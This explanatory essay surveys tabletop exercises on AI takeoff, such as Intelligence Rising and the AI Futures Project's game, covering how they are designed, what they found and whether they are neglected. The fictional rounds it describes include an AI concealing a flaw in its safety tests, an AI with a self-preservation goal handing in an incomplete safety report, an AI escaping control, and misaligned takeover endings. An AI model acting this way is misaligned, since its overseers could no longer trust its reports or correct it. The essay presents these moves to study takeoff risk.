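# Tabletop exercises on AI takeoff for government and company decision makers, and whether they are neglected

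## What a tabletop exercise on AI takeoff is

A tabletop exercise on AI takeoff is a session in which people play governments, AI companies and sometimes an AI system, and decide what to do as the AI in a fictional scenario becomes far more capable within months or a few years. Billy Perrigo described one such session, held in Paris, in *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (Time, September 2025). The twelve players were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, when the fictional year was 2026, the team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator said this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which has the most advanced chip plants. Human-level AI soon looked achievable in 2027, but no team had put any resources into safety that turn. One team eventually released a powerful model without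 being sure it was safe. In the story, the model improved itself, found software flaws that let it escape human control, and killed everyone.

Most designers call the moderator in Paris a facilitator, the person who runs the session, presents the scenario and guides the discussion. A turn is one round of play and represents a set period of time in the scenario. Adjudication, such as the decision to raise the odds of an invasion, means determining what follows from the players' moves, using rules, dice or the facilitator's judgement.

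AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, often because AI does the AI research. According to Time, a company with an AI as good as a human software engineer could run a million copies and get years of progress almost at once. Many people call the starting point artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do about any intellectual task a person can. Definitions vary, and Time uses a stricter one, an AI that does almost any task better, faster and more cheaply than a person. The far end is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group that also designs takeoff exercises, describes it as "smarter than humans in every way". A decision maker is someone who has authority over what a government or an AI company does, or who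 directly advises someone who does. Time's description of the Paris players includes no serving official.

The terms "tabletop exercise" and "wargame" overlap. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US emergency agency FEMA, describes a tabletop exercise as a discussion of a simulated emergency. In the basic kind, the scenario stays fixed while the group works through a list of problems. In the advanced kind, the facilitator brings in scripted messages that change the scenario, and the players' decisions feed into the story. In a wargame, as the British Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) defines it, players' decisions shape events and events shape the next decisions, usually against live opponents. Many takeoff exercises would fit that definition. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) classes Intelligence Rising,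 the game played in Paris, as a tabletop exercise, although its teams compete and their moves have consequences. An editor of the *Tabletop exercises* entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, thought the two terms roughly synonymous and chose "tabletop exercise" because "wargame" sounds militaristic. Knowing whether players' choices change what they face next is therefore more useful than knowing which term a session uses.

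### The parts, and one turn

Every exercise starts from a scenario. The AI Futures Project's scenario begins in January 2028, just after a leading US company has built an AI that works like a remote employee, according to the event page for the *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* of the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance. RAND, the American policy research organisation, starts with an acute national security or economic crisis that also indicates where AI is heading.

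Players' roles differ between exercises. Intelligence Rising usually has four teams, a mix of governments and technology companies, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). RAND puts all players on a single simulated committee of the US National Security Council, where they argue as colleagues and have to agree on advice to the president, rather than scheming against rivals as the Paris players did.

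Exercises differ in how much simulated time each turn covers. The AI Futures Project's exercise moves month by month, while each turn of Intelligence Rising represents two years, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of CSER, the Cambridge centre that hosts the game. The pace matters because an exercise that ends before players see the consequences of their decisions is only a discussion. The sessions themselves are short. Intelligence Rising takes four to five hours, and the RAND sessions described by Girven, a member of RAND's team, take two.

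The Ministry of Defence distinguishes four ways of adjudicating. An adjudicator can rely on professional judgement alone ("free"), follow fixed rules and data ("rigid"), follow the rules but overrule them when they give an unreasonable result ("semi-rigid"), or go with the participants' shared opinion. Free adjudication can handle any move a player invents, but it makes the story depend on one person's view of the world, as Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) acknowledged about the early, unstructured form of their game in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*. Fixed rules are easier to inspect, but they also reflect somebody's view of the world.

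A debrief follows the game. In the sessions that Avin and colleagues ran, the facilitator revealed any secret information, and the players judged how their roles had done against their goals and noted where they disagreed with the adjudication. Ideally, the exercise also produces an after-action report, a written account of what participants decided, asked for and disagreed about. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) is a report of this kind that pools 26 RAND games on economic disruption. The record is often thinner. For example, the facilitators of Intelligence Rising filled in their documentation form for 17 of the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed.

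In an invented example, it is March 2029 and a US company called Halden has an AI that does most of the company's research. Four people play Halden's chief executive, the US president, China's leader and the AI, and each turn covers three months. In one turn, the chief executive secretly moves nearly all of Halden's computing power into further AI research and assures the president that nothing has changed. The president orders a security review, due in six months. China's leader tries to steal the model. The person playing the AI tells the facilitator in a note that the AI has found a flaw in the tests Halden runs on it and will keep quiet about it.

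Under the rules, that much computing power doubles the speed of the research. The rules don't cover the theft, so the facilitator judges Halden's security to be poor, gives the attempt a one-in-three chance and rolls a die. It comes up two, and the theft succeeds. The facilitator then reads out the news for June: Halden's AI now outperforms the company's whole research staff, and a Chinese firm has announced a model that resembles Halden's. The next turn starts with the president's review still three months away.

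In the debrief, the players learn what had been kept secret. The person playing the president says that a weekly report from Halden would have been more useful than the review. The note-taker records this, and also that nobody at the table knew which official could have ordered Halden to stop. If the die had shown a five, the discussion of China would have gone differently, but the gap in authority would probably still have come up.

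### Finding out, training and persuading

Organisers run these sessions to learn something, to train the participants, or to persuade them, and they often want to do all three in one session. In a 1966 US Naval War College text that the Ministry of Defence still quotes, Francis McHugh advised designers to aim a game at giving commanders either experience or information. A game designed for one purpose usually serves the other to some extent, but the two place different demands on the design.

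A game run for research succeeds if it turns up something true that the organisers did not already know. It needs careful notes, repeated runs and enough freedom for the players to surprise the designer. *The Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework*, from the British Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub, treats the findings as the product and the session as the way to get them. A game run for training succeeds if participants later handle a real event better. It can use the same scripted crisis year after year and needs hardly any report. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* describes the sessions largely as preparation for policymakers and industry leaders, though it also mentions testing strategies.

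The game can persuade players of something new, but it can't establish whether their new belief is correct. Ross Gruetzemacher, who moderated in Paris and helped create Intelligence Rising, told Time that players should leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". The game's creators believe that very powerful AI is probably a few years off and probably dangerous, and they wrote this view into the rules. So the extinction at the end is poor evidence that a race to AGI ends in extinction. The players' behavior is slightly more informative, because they kept racing after the moderator had told them where it led, though a game with teams and a technology to reach first encourages racing.

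The stated aims of Intelligence Rising have changed. In 2020, Avin and colleagues described its aims as training and exploring possible futures. By 2025, Gruetzemacher and colleagues described them as exploration and raising awareness of catastrophic and existential risks.

An exercise can both find something out and persuade people of it. The Ministry of Defence describes a business wargame at FMC Corporation, a maker of armoured vehicles whose head favoured a merger with a division of General Dynamics. In the game, his team could not strike the deal and found a better partner. He made them think again, and they replayed the game several times from different assumptions, reaching the same answer until he gave in. He had good reason to be persuaded because the result held when the assumptions changed, which a single dramatic session cannot show.

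### Where the method comes from, and why AI

Modern wargaming began in Prussia in the 1820s, when two officers, von Reiswitz and his son, wrote instructions for playing out tactical manoeuvres and showed them to the chief of the general staff, who introduced the practice to the army. The best argument for wargaming is still a case like the British game of 1905, which the Ministry of Defence recounts. Major General Grierson spent five months playing through a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to carry the British army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 vessels were running by the tenth day and the crossing took 34 days, so Britain reworked its plans.

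By the 1960s analysts were gaming nuclear catastrophes, and Herman Kahn at RAND was pioneering scenario analysis, in which planners prepare for several plausible futures instead of just one. According to Avin and colleagues, wargames that had once been about territory and troops expanded to include diplomacy and nuclear escalation. These wargames are the closest to takeoff exercises because the players are governments under pressure. Takeoff exercises also draw on emergency management, from which they borrowed the habit of asking who is responsible for what. FEMA distinguishes the tabletop, where people talk through a response, from the drill, where they carry out a single function such as an evacuation, and from the full-scale exercise, which may send people and equipment to a site.

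Grierson could find out how many ships there were, but takeoff has no past case to study. Expert predictions are not a very good substitute, and Avin (2024) lists biases, partial perspectives, non-linear trends and hidden feedback among the reasons they fare poorly. Avin and colleagues argued that role-play suits the problem, using conditions borrowed from the scholar Edward Parson. The outcome should depend on the interacting decisions of several parties, their options should be unclear, and many complex organisations may have to work together. They added two conditions from the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, that large changes should be expected and that the decision makers should be in conflict. A race between two great powers and a handful of companies meets all of these conditions, if one accepts that large changes are coming.

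Experiments also offer some support for these exercises. Green, Graefe and Armstrong found that experts and novices alike forecast badly when told to put themselves in the shoes of the parties to a conflict. When people took on the roles and dealt with one another, their joint decisions came much closer to what the real parties had done. But the researchers could compare those forecasts with real decisions. There are no such decisions to compare with for an AI takeoff, and one of the parties may be a machine whose motives no player knows how to imitate.

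Avin and colleagues admit that the format also introduces a distortion. They assume rapid progress partly because they cannot realistically simulate the politics of 2050 or 2100, and partly because it makes the game more dramatic. They say they point this out in every debrief.

### Which exercises count

In a takeoff exercise, AI that is at or near human level keeps improving while the players make decisions, and they have to deal with that improvement. A drill on present-day misuse doesn't need this feature. In October 2026, for example, AI companies were rehearsing for the aftermath of a major cyberattack that they expected within six to twelve months and that might cut off banking, internet access, power or water. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, interpreted the rehearsals as preparation for a political revolt against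 the companies' products. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, argued that they repeated a script that cyber policy has followed for thirty years, in which the press treats the scenario itself as evidence of the threat. These drills may be worth running, but they aren't takeoff exercises, because they would make sense even if AI never improved again. Lawson's criticism also applies to takeoff exercises that are meant to persuade.

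Some exercises are hard to classify. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), another report in RAND's series, describes ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. RAND runs this under the heading "Day After AGI", but the players mostly deal with a disease and an arms race. These exercises wouldn't belong in a strict count of takeoff exercises, but anyone counting the officials who have practised decisions about very capable AI would want to include them.

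Wargames that use AI only as a tool are easier to distinguish from takeoff exercises, in which AI is the subject and a person normally plays the AI. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI players act for two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames in which language models take part should not inform policy without an auditable safety case, because the model's wording can determine both what an actor attempts and what then happens in the game.

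In October 2024, someone who knew of two efforts to run takeoff exercises with decision makers took this as a sign that the work was not particularly neglected. RAND alone now counts hundreds of sessions. The remaining questions are whether the people who would have to make decisions during a takeoff still get less of this practice than they could use, and whether another exercise would do more good than the same effort spent on something else.

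## How the AI Futures Project's takeoff exercise works

Any group can apply through an online form to play the AI Futures Project's exercise, led by either the project's staff or the group's own facilitator. A session takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI.

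The project has released little about the rules. When it sought someone to build an online version in *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, one interested volunteer had to ask whether the mechanics were described anywhere. Outsiders know the game mostly from people who have played it.

### The starting position

The game starts in April 2027 of *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. OpenBrain, a fictional US company, has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. China has stolen the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

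In the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its AI coder, which do the work of 50,000 top human programmers at thirty times human speed. Its search for better training methods goes only four times as fast as it would without AI, partly because testing new ideas still takes computing power. The company's safety staff are trying to train the model to be honest. They catch fewer lies than before, but can't tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying. China's position is slightly worse in the scenario than in the project's summary of the game, because its spies stole a model in February, before the superhuman coder existed.

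The designers start here because they consider it the last moment in their story that is close to a robust prediction. They thought it unlikely that a government would intervene significantly before a company had automated research engineering, or that any company's security would soon be good enough to keep China out. They also thought the race was getting closer. After April 2027, they expect governments to consider extreme moves. Nobody can forecast these by extending a trend line, so it becomes useful to have people make the decisions.

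This is a sensible way to use four hours, but it means players can't change the most disputed assumptions. Someone who thinks that governments would step in earlier, or that superintelligence would arrive many years after a superhuman coder, has to play as if the designers were right.

The exercise's start date matters less than the state of the technology. In November 2025, the project added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been its single most likely year for AGI and that its median estimates were somewhat later. In an interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo put the median for full automation of AI research at the end of 2028 (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The Montréal session moved the start date to January 2028 and kept roughly the same kind of AI.

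### Roles, rounds and dice

The usual roles are the US president, the heads of the leading AI companies, China, and the AI. Some sessions also have a player for Europe. Steven Adler, an AI researcher who wrote about a session in 2025, sat at a table of a dozen. One person played the president, another the president's chief of staff, and another the entire AI safety community. The organisers had picked each person for a part, and the players drew on their own experience in fields such as AI and national security.

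The way roles are cast affects the game from the start. One player represents the whole AI safety community, so the game leaves out that community's many internal disagreements, including over whether to work inside AI companies. The president, by contrast, has a chief of staff who can disagree.

Each round in Adler's session lasted 30 minutes and represented a few months, compared with one month in the Montréal session. With each round, the AI became more capable, including at training its successors, at the speed forecast in *AI 2027*. That forecast sets the default pace, and the facilitator, who came from the project in Adler's session, has to work out what the players' decisions change.

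The AI player begins by rolling dice for the AI's values. The project's staff believe, as Adler does, that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as their developers want, so a powerful AI might turn out well or badly partly by luck. Adler rolled badly. His AI wasn't malicious, but it would choose its own survival over doing right by humanity. In a 2026 session, the AI player drew the AI's goals from a distribution that included aligned goals, misaligned goals and mixtures of the two.

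Adler noted that because he is not a superintelligence, the plans he made while playing the AI were probably all worse than a real one's would be. A facilitator can compensate by letting the AI's plans succeed more easily than the player's description justifies, but then the AI's strength depends on how generous the facilitator is.

### One round, April to June 2027

The following round is invented, but its figures come from the scenario. The facilitator says that OpenBrain has 20 percent of the world's AI computing power, all US companies together have 70 percent, and China has 10 percent, nearly all of it in one national project.

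OpenBrain's chief executive takes the president and the chief of staff into the corridor and asks for the rival companies' data centres. The Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president emergency powers over private industry, might allow this, and the transfer would raise OpenBrain's share from 20 to 50 percent. The chief of staff expects lawsuits, but the president decides to do it.

China's player still has a spy at OpenBrain and hears about the plan. China offers a treaty under which both countries would stop training more capable models. The president takes this as a sign that China is losing and sets the offer aside. Meanwhile, the person playing the safety community, who has no formal power, spends most of the half hour trying to persuade the chief executive to let outsiders test the model. The chief executive instead asks the model for a report on its own safety. The AI player,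 who has drawn self-preservation as a goal, hands in a report that is accurate but incomplete.

The facilitator must now decide how quickly a government can take over companies' data centres. The companies go to court, and the facilitator rules that only a third of the machines change hands by June, which brings OpenBrain to 30 percent. China launches a cyberattack that disables one site for a few weeks. The facilitator then announces the new state of the technology. In the scenario, OpenBrain's research runs at four times the normal speed in spring and ten times by June, so these two months produce eight to twenty months of ordinary progress in training methods. The president may reconsider the treaty in the next round, with much less time left.

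If the president had accepted the treaty at once, the facilitator would have had to stop relying on the forecast and judge whether each side kept its word, how anyone could check, and what the AI did in the meantime. The project's detailed research on how a race might go helps when the players race, but more depends on the facilitator's judgement when they try something unusual.

A player made a similar complaint in a comment on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a game designer's proposal for a larger exercise. The player wanted accurate responses to people's creative strategies but felt that the game master only had time for quick, improvised rulings. The session also lasted more than six hours, and the player thought they had learned about as much from *The Endgame*, a lighter game for about 40 players that took an hour and a half.

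### How the games end

Most sessions end with the development of superintelligence. According to the AI Futures Project's description, governments sometimes fail to act, which leaves power with the leading company. The AI follows human intentions in some games and is misaligned in others. Every game has cyberattacks, some have an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a third world war. The project has published no full tally, so outsiders can't tell how often a misaligned AI won or whether the games with a war had anything else in common.

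Two of these results depend heavily on the game's design. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, eight months after the game starts. At a few months a round, players reach it in three or four rounds, or about two hours, unless someone stops the research. It would be surprising if most games ended any other way. Dice also determine, at least partly, whether the AI is misaligned, so the share of games with a misaligned AI reflects the odds the designers chose. We can learn more from the games about what the humans do once they have such an AI, such as whether they notice the misalignment and whether they are willing to give up a lead over a rival.

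The players and the facilitator introduce the wars and invasions, which seem to vary with the group. Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, ran the exercise once unchanged and then rewrote it. *AGI animals wargame* describes a session it held in Warsaw in September 2025, where 19 leaders of the animal movement played four rounds over three hours. The story began in January 2029, with China exporting AI-run chicken farming to Africa. US companies announced AGI after the second round, an agreement to pause AI soon collapsed, and by the last round the great powers were preparing for war.

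All of Sentient Futures' runs ended in escalation between the United States and China, whereas the AI Futures Project reports a world war in only a few of its own. One reason may be that the Warsaw story included a trade conflict from the start. The organisers warned that the game was only as good as the participants' ability to think like the people they were playing. They said next time they would make players spend more of their moves on animals and fewer on the AI race, which suggests that the format strongly encourages players to focus on the race.

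### When the president wants to stop, and when China does

The project also runs variants in which one government behaves better than the designers expect. One variant resembles "Plan A", the project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. In it, an unusually competent US president who is very worried about AI leads an international agreement to pause it for as long as possible. In "Optimal China", which a group played in 2026, the Chinese government is the competent and worried one, and it considers both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable, while the companies, Europe and the safety community act roughly as the players expect them to in reality. One participant played both variants. The humans easily won the Plan A game because they managed to pause AI, but the AIs easily won Optimal China.

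The participant attributed the difference to what each country gets without a deal. The United States probably wins the race, at some risk that the AI takes over, and China probably loses. China will therefore accept almost any terms that give it a share of the future when the United States proposes a pause. In the Plan A game, China couldn't even get economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. When China proposes a pause itself, it has little to offer.

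The American player's willingness to make a deal depends heavily on how likely they think an AI takeover is. As a rough illustration, suppose winning the race is worth 100 to the United States and an AI takeover is worth nothing to anyone. If the president thinks a takeover has a 10 percent chance, racing is worth 90, and a deal has to offer more than that. At 60 percent, racing is worth only 40, and an equal split, worth 50, looks attractive. The Plan A variant starts with a president who already holds something like the second belief, so much of the persuading that a real agreement would need has happened before the game begins.

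Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly in the 2026 session by pushing harder for an early deal, and he wanted to try the variant again. He accepted that China's position was difficult. The game started about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to act. One session of each variant can't settle this, particularly as the AI's goals differ from game to game. The AI in Optimal China wanted power, within some ethical limits. If better goals had been drawn, the AI might have saved the humans despite their failure to agree.

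In that session, the companies' safety tests missed the problem because they mostly checked for flagrantly bad actions, which this AI would not have taken. The AI gained influence largely by advising people, and the participant doubted that real systems would be as persuasive as they are in these games. The AI also had some commitment to OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The players took this to mean that principles such as human rights came first and the operator's standing instructions second. So during a power struggle inside an American company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write those instructions.

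Non-nuclear missile strikes destroyed many of the world's data centres in the same game, which made Taiwan more important. If Taiwan's factories add 3 percent to the world's stock of AI chips each month, and strikes destroy two thirds of the stock, a month of production then adds 9 percent to what remains. The participant pointed out that Taiwan could also become more important if someone invented a much more efficient kind of AI that needed a new kind of chip.

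One reader of the participant's account objected to the small number of AIs. The reader expected thousands or millions of equally intelligent AIs with different goals, because a model's goals come largely from the instructions it receives. The answer was that the game allowed for this, but computing power was very unevenly distributed. The leading company's copies, all with nearly the same instructions, made up 20 percent of the world's AIs at first and slightly more than half at one point. The five largest groups held around 90 percent of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. The public had the best models for part of the game, but this made little difference to the outcome. It might have mattered more if the players had agreed on a pause, which would have given everyone else time to catch up.

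### From the games to *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*

The project used its games as research before it had a scenario to base them on. About 25 exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed *AI 2027*. The project wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then discarded that version and started again. It says the exercises forced it to be much more concrete than people usually are when discussing AI. The person playing the AI has to say what the AI does next, and the person playing the president can respond, whereas an essay can simply claim that a superintelligence would find some way to win.

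The exercise now takes its pace from *AI 2027*, so the two no longer provide independent support for each other. If a new session ends much as the scenario does, that is partly because the players started from a point in the scenario and moved at its pace.

The project reports more than a dozen exercises with hundreds of different people in its credits for *AI 2027*, and about 25 exercises in the scenario's introduction. Its highest figure is "over 30 iterations". The higher figures fit better with hundreds of people, because a dozen sessions of 14 players would have only 168 seats. Thirty sessions of 8 to 14 players would have 240 to 420 seats, some of them filled by people who played twice. None of these figures includes the games of 2026, so the total is probably higher by now.

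The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* on July 9, 2026, after a year of work. The project presents it as a recommendation, whereas *AI 2027* was meant as a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, companies make their AI research public, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. If the deal breaks down, the countries destroy the data centres they have built since signing it, so that a new race wouldn't start with far more computing power than the old one. The project lists tabletop exercises among its sources, along with conversations with policymakers, national security experts and staff at AI companies.

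The authors wrote the plan as a story to test it through what they call scenario scrutiny, which means describing in detail a plausible world where a policy succeeds and seeing where the description becomes hard to believe. A game can make this test harder because some of the players have reasons to wreck the policy. The humans' easy win in the Plan A game shouldn't reassure anyone much, though. The authors give something like the plan only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, as Rodriguez and Cox report, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

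Csaba Tóth, a reader who commented on the announcement, thought the politics were the plan's weak point. The plan seemed to Tóth to need political leaders who, by 2028, already see AI as a race to superintelligence with China, and it left out the possibility that the US government would take over the AI companies. An organiser could easily test this objection by casting a president who finds superintelligence absurd and the companies too powerful, then seeing whether any deal with China survived.

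On its donation page, the AI Futures Project says it is developing further exercises for decision makers. The online version would instead have language models play the other characters, with no human facilitator, and the project hopes that millions of people will eventually play it. It could also record every game, which would finally produce a tally of outcomes. But a language model would then decide much of what follows from each move, as Matlin warned against, and the tally might reflect the model as much as the players.

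## How the strategy game Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising, the game behind the Paris session, has many more written rules than the AI Futures Project's exercise. Its players also partly determine the speed of AI progress. Each team chooses which technologies its researchers work on, and dice rolls determine whether the work succeeds. The facilitator doesn't follow a month-by-month forecast.

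### From a three-person role-play to a charity

The game began in July 2017, when Shahar Avin of CSER visited the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. He acted out an AI future with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, who worked there, and according to CSER it "did not end well". Avin then got a seed grant and developed the exercise over the next two years with Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox.

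These first versions had hardly any rules. Players picked their own roles and could attempt anything, and the facilitator decided what happened, sometimes with the help of a random number generator. Avin and colleagues asked players to be realistic but not too cautious, so about one action in ten should be something they gave only a 10 percent chance of happening. In one Cambridge game, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 percent, most people content thanks to a universal basic income, and China about to settle 10,000 people on Mars. Someone had built an AGI, and sources in the story were between 25 and 75 percent confident that it was safe. All these details, including the exact unemployment figure, came from the players' choices and one facilitator's idea of where they would lead.

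After more than 30 events with 3 to 70 players each, the designers found it hard to see patterns because the scenarios differed so much. In the late summer of 2019, they spent five days in Oxford with a wider group, including Eran Dror and Anders Sandberg, and turned the exercise into a game with fixed roles and a fixed list of technologies. The game had eight players: a president and a defence chief for each of the two governments, and a chief executive and a head of AI research for each of two companies, Google's parent Alphabet and the Chinese firm Tencent.

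The long list of technologies overwhelmed some players, who chose at random or took the first option that looked good enough. A second workshop in February 2020 and the move online during the pandemic led the designers to simplify the list. They also added formal conditions for winning and losing. They began testing the online version in April 2020 and returned to in-person games in 2022, with players still using laptops or phones for the game materials. The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay, which CSER says was founded in 2022, now runs the game. The designers transferred their rights in the game to the charity in 2024.

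### Teams, powers and research

*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a short briefing for players, lists four teams: the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. Each team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (persuasion, legislation and the ability to attract people), cyber power and budget. Each also has AI "talent", which covers researchers, data and computing power. The teams share one score for global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10.

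A game has four to six rounds of about half an hour. In each round, the teams negotiate and then each choose two actions, at least one of them public. An action can be almost anything, from a visa scheme to a naval blockade. The designers allowed only two because they wanted attention to be scarce. For example, a US president who uses both actions on the next election does nothing about AI for two years. The teams commit to their actions before they know what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then works out all the results together.

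Every team must also assign all its talent to research. The technologies form a tree with two branches, one for language and models of the world and the other for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Earlier technologies unlock later ones, along with products and capabilities that raise a team's scores. Many of these create "concerns", such as disinformation or unemployment, which wear down global stability unless somebody deals with them.

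The fourth and last level of the tree offers either AGI, here meaning a system that pursues goals on its own, or "comprehensive AI services", a collection of AI tools that together can do about as much without one agent controlling them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call both radically transformative AI because they expect either one to change life as much as farming or the steam engine did.

A team wins if it develops one of these systems safely, or if one of its four powers stays at least three points above the next highest for a full round. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if anyone develops such a system without enough safety measures. A dice roll usually determines whether a system is safe, though facilitators differed in how they handled this.

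Dice rolls also help decide political outcomes. The United States holds an election every second round, and the result depends on a roll and on conditions such as unemployment or foreign interference. A US government that tries to nationalise a company faces an extra roll for resistance from Congress or the courts. If the teams sign a treaty on AI, the facilitator can ask each of them in secret whether it will comply. Cheating is easier if the teams have put little work into verification.

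### One round in numbers

The events in this round are invented, but the dice rules and rewards come from the briefing. Each six-sided die succeeds on a 5 or a 6, a one in three chance. In the 2020 version, a research project got one die for each unit of talent. The briefing doesn't specify how many successes a project needs, so this example assumes one is enough. A project with *n* dice then has a 1 − (2/3)ⁿ chance of success.

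Alphabet has four units of talent. It puts three into a general language model, which gives a 70 percent chance of success, and one into safety research, which gives 33 percent. Putting all four into the model would have raised its chance to 80 percent. The fourth unit therefore adds 33 percentage points to the safety project's chance but would have added only 10 to the model's, so at these odds a company has little reason to neglect safety altogether. Alphabet rolls a 2, a 5 and a 3 for the model, which succeeds, and a 4 for safety, which fails.

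The finished model gives Alphabet one more unit of talent. It also unlocks a product that finishes users' prompts, worth one point of budget, and a capability for automated propaganda, worth one point of soft power. With five dice, Alphabet's next project would have an 87 percent chance of success. Successful research makes later research more likely to succeed, so a team that starts slowly struggles to catch up.

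China has 6 points of cyber power and the United States, in second place, has 4. China's public action is a proposal to share safety research. Its secret action is to train more hackers, and the facilitator grants it two dice, which give a 56 percent chance of success. One die shows a six, so China moves to 7, three points ahead. The United States has used its two actions on visas for AI researchers and on the coming election. It now has one round to gain a point of cyber power or take one away from China, or it loses even though no one has built AGI.

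A similar threat ended a treaty in one of the online games. The United States had spent several rounds negotiating an agreement that all four teams would stop most research on new capabilities and work on safety. Companies that nobody was playing continued their research, and China secretly built up its cyber power until it was close to winning. The US team agreed to let Alphabet break the treaty to develop cyber weapons, but Alphabet pursued AGI instead. China attacked Alphabet's servers and headquarters, which left the company with only one die to roll for AGI, and the roll failed. The United States retaliated with nuclear weapons, but China won.

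The attack on California happened partly because Alphabet's player, who had wanted to do the research in secret, hadn't understood how secret actions worked. In the same game, China's player typed up a new draft of the treaty without a line forbidding China to hack, and the US player signed in a hurry without noticing. This was possible because players wrote the treaties themselves instead of choosing from a menu.

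The US player was troubled afterwards by how easily they had risked everyone's survival. They also pointed out that under the rules, one team could win or all teams could lose, but the teams could not win together.

### What three facilitators remember of 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew their findings from 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher had facilitated all of them, sometimes in pairs. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, gave each facilitator a summary of the forms they had filled in after their games. Each facilitator then wrote down separately what decision makers should know, which storylines recurred and how their views had changed. The three then grouped their answers on a shared online whiteboard.

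The study therefore reports what three people remember and could agree on. Nobody coded transcripts of the games. Most findings use phrases such as "in most games" or "quite a few" instead of counts, and readers cannot check them against a record.

In most games, governments raced one another through companies that they funded, bought from or partnered with. States raced each other directly in a large minority of games, which often required a government to nationalise a company. Companies also raced each other, almost always when their research was public. Their players spent much of their time telling both governments how much safety mattered, but put most of their talent into the next technology. Near the end, they hurried to fill the gaps in safety and tried to get somebody else to pay for it.

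No team postponed launching a radically transformative system because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator offered them that choice in almost every game. This is the study's most striking result, because many of the players came from backgrounds where AI safety is a common concern. The game's format may partly explain it, since a team that waits in the last round ends the game without winning, while a real company that waits a year still exists afterward. In the online game described above, China did spend years checking its system before fully deploying it, but only after it had beaten its rivals.

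Players rarely agreed to slow down or to develop advanced AI jointly, and when they did, at least one party usually cheated. Deals rushed through near the end mostly failed. The best outcomes followed from early attention to the problem, trust built over years and a treaty with strong verification. Pausing before the last level of the tree also helped in many cases, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that such caution may be less realistic.

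When teams didn't make a deal, several often reached the last level in the same round. Each rolled separately for safety, and a single failure meant a bad ending for everyone. If each system independently has an 80 percent chance of being safe, two systems are both safe 64 percent of the time and three are all safe only 51 percent of the time. Under these rules, the risk rises with the number of systems however anyone plays. In reality, however, developers who copied each other's safety methods would tend to succeed or fail together.

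In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In around a third of the most recent games, China moved against Taiwan mainly to control its chip factories. This slowed American companies considerably and left the world less stable, but it didn't stop AI progress. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. The facilitators say military conflict never improved the ending, and they have become more worried about a war over AI since they started running the game. They also now think the two powers would need to promise each other continued independence before either launched such a system, because the losing side would otherwise see the launch as a threat to its existence.

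Theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events. One bloc often led in AI research while its rival led in cyber power, so a successful theft in the last round could put the rival ahead. The facilitators found a build-up of cyber power more destabilising than a build-up of troops, possibly because a team could do it in secret. They also noticed that players seemed to regard hacking as a smaller breach of international norms than using force.

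The findings about individual countries are weaker. Players usually portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, and more predictable. A switch from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted earlier agreements. But most players came from the United States and Europe. The facilitators observed that these players were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders, and that even Americans struggled to switch between presidents of different parties. The results may therefore reflect how the players imagine Beijing and the Republican Party more than how either would act.

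### What the rules settle in advance

Some of the findings result directly from the game's design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that governments reacted late, with policies that dealt with the last round's problems, while global stability fell from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth round. But they also say that they built the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems for governments unless governments acted early. Players could have acted early but seldom did, even after watching the cycle repeat several times. The facilitators also found that China had an advantage because it could nationalise its companies more easily, but the rules guarantee some of this advantage by requiring an extra roll for American nationalisation.

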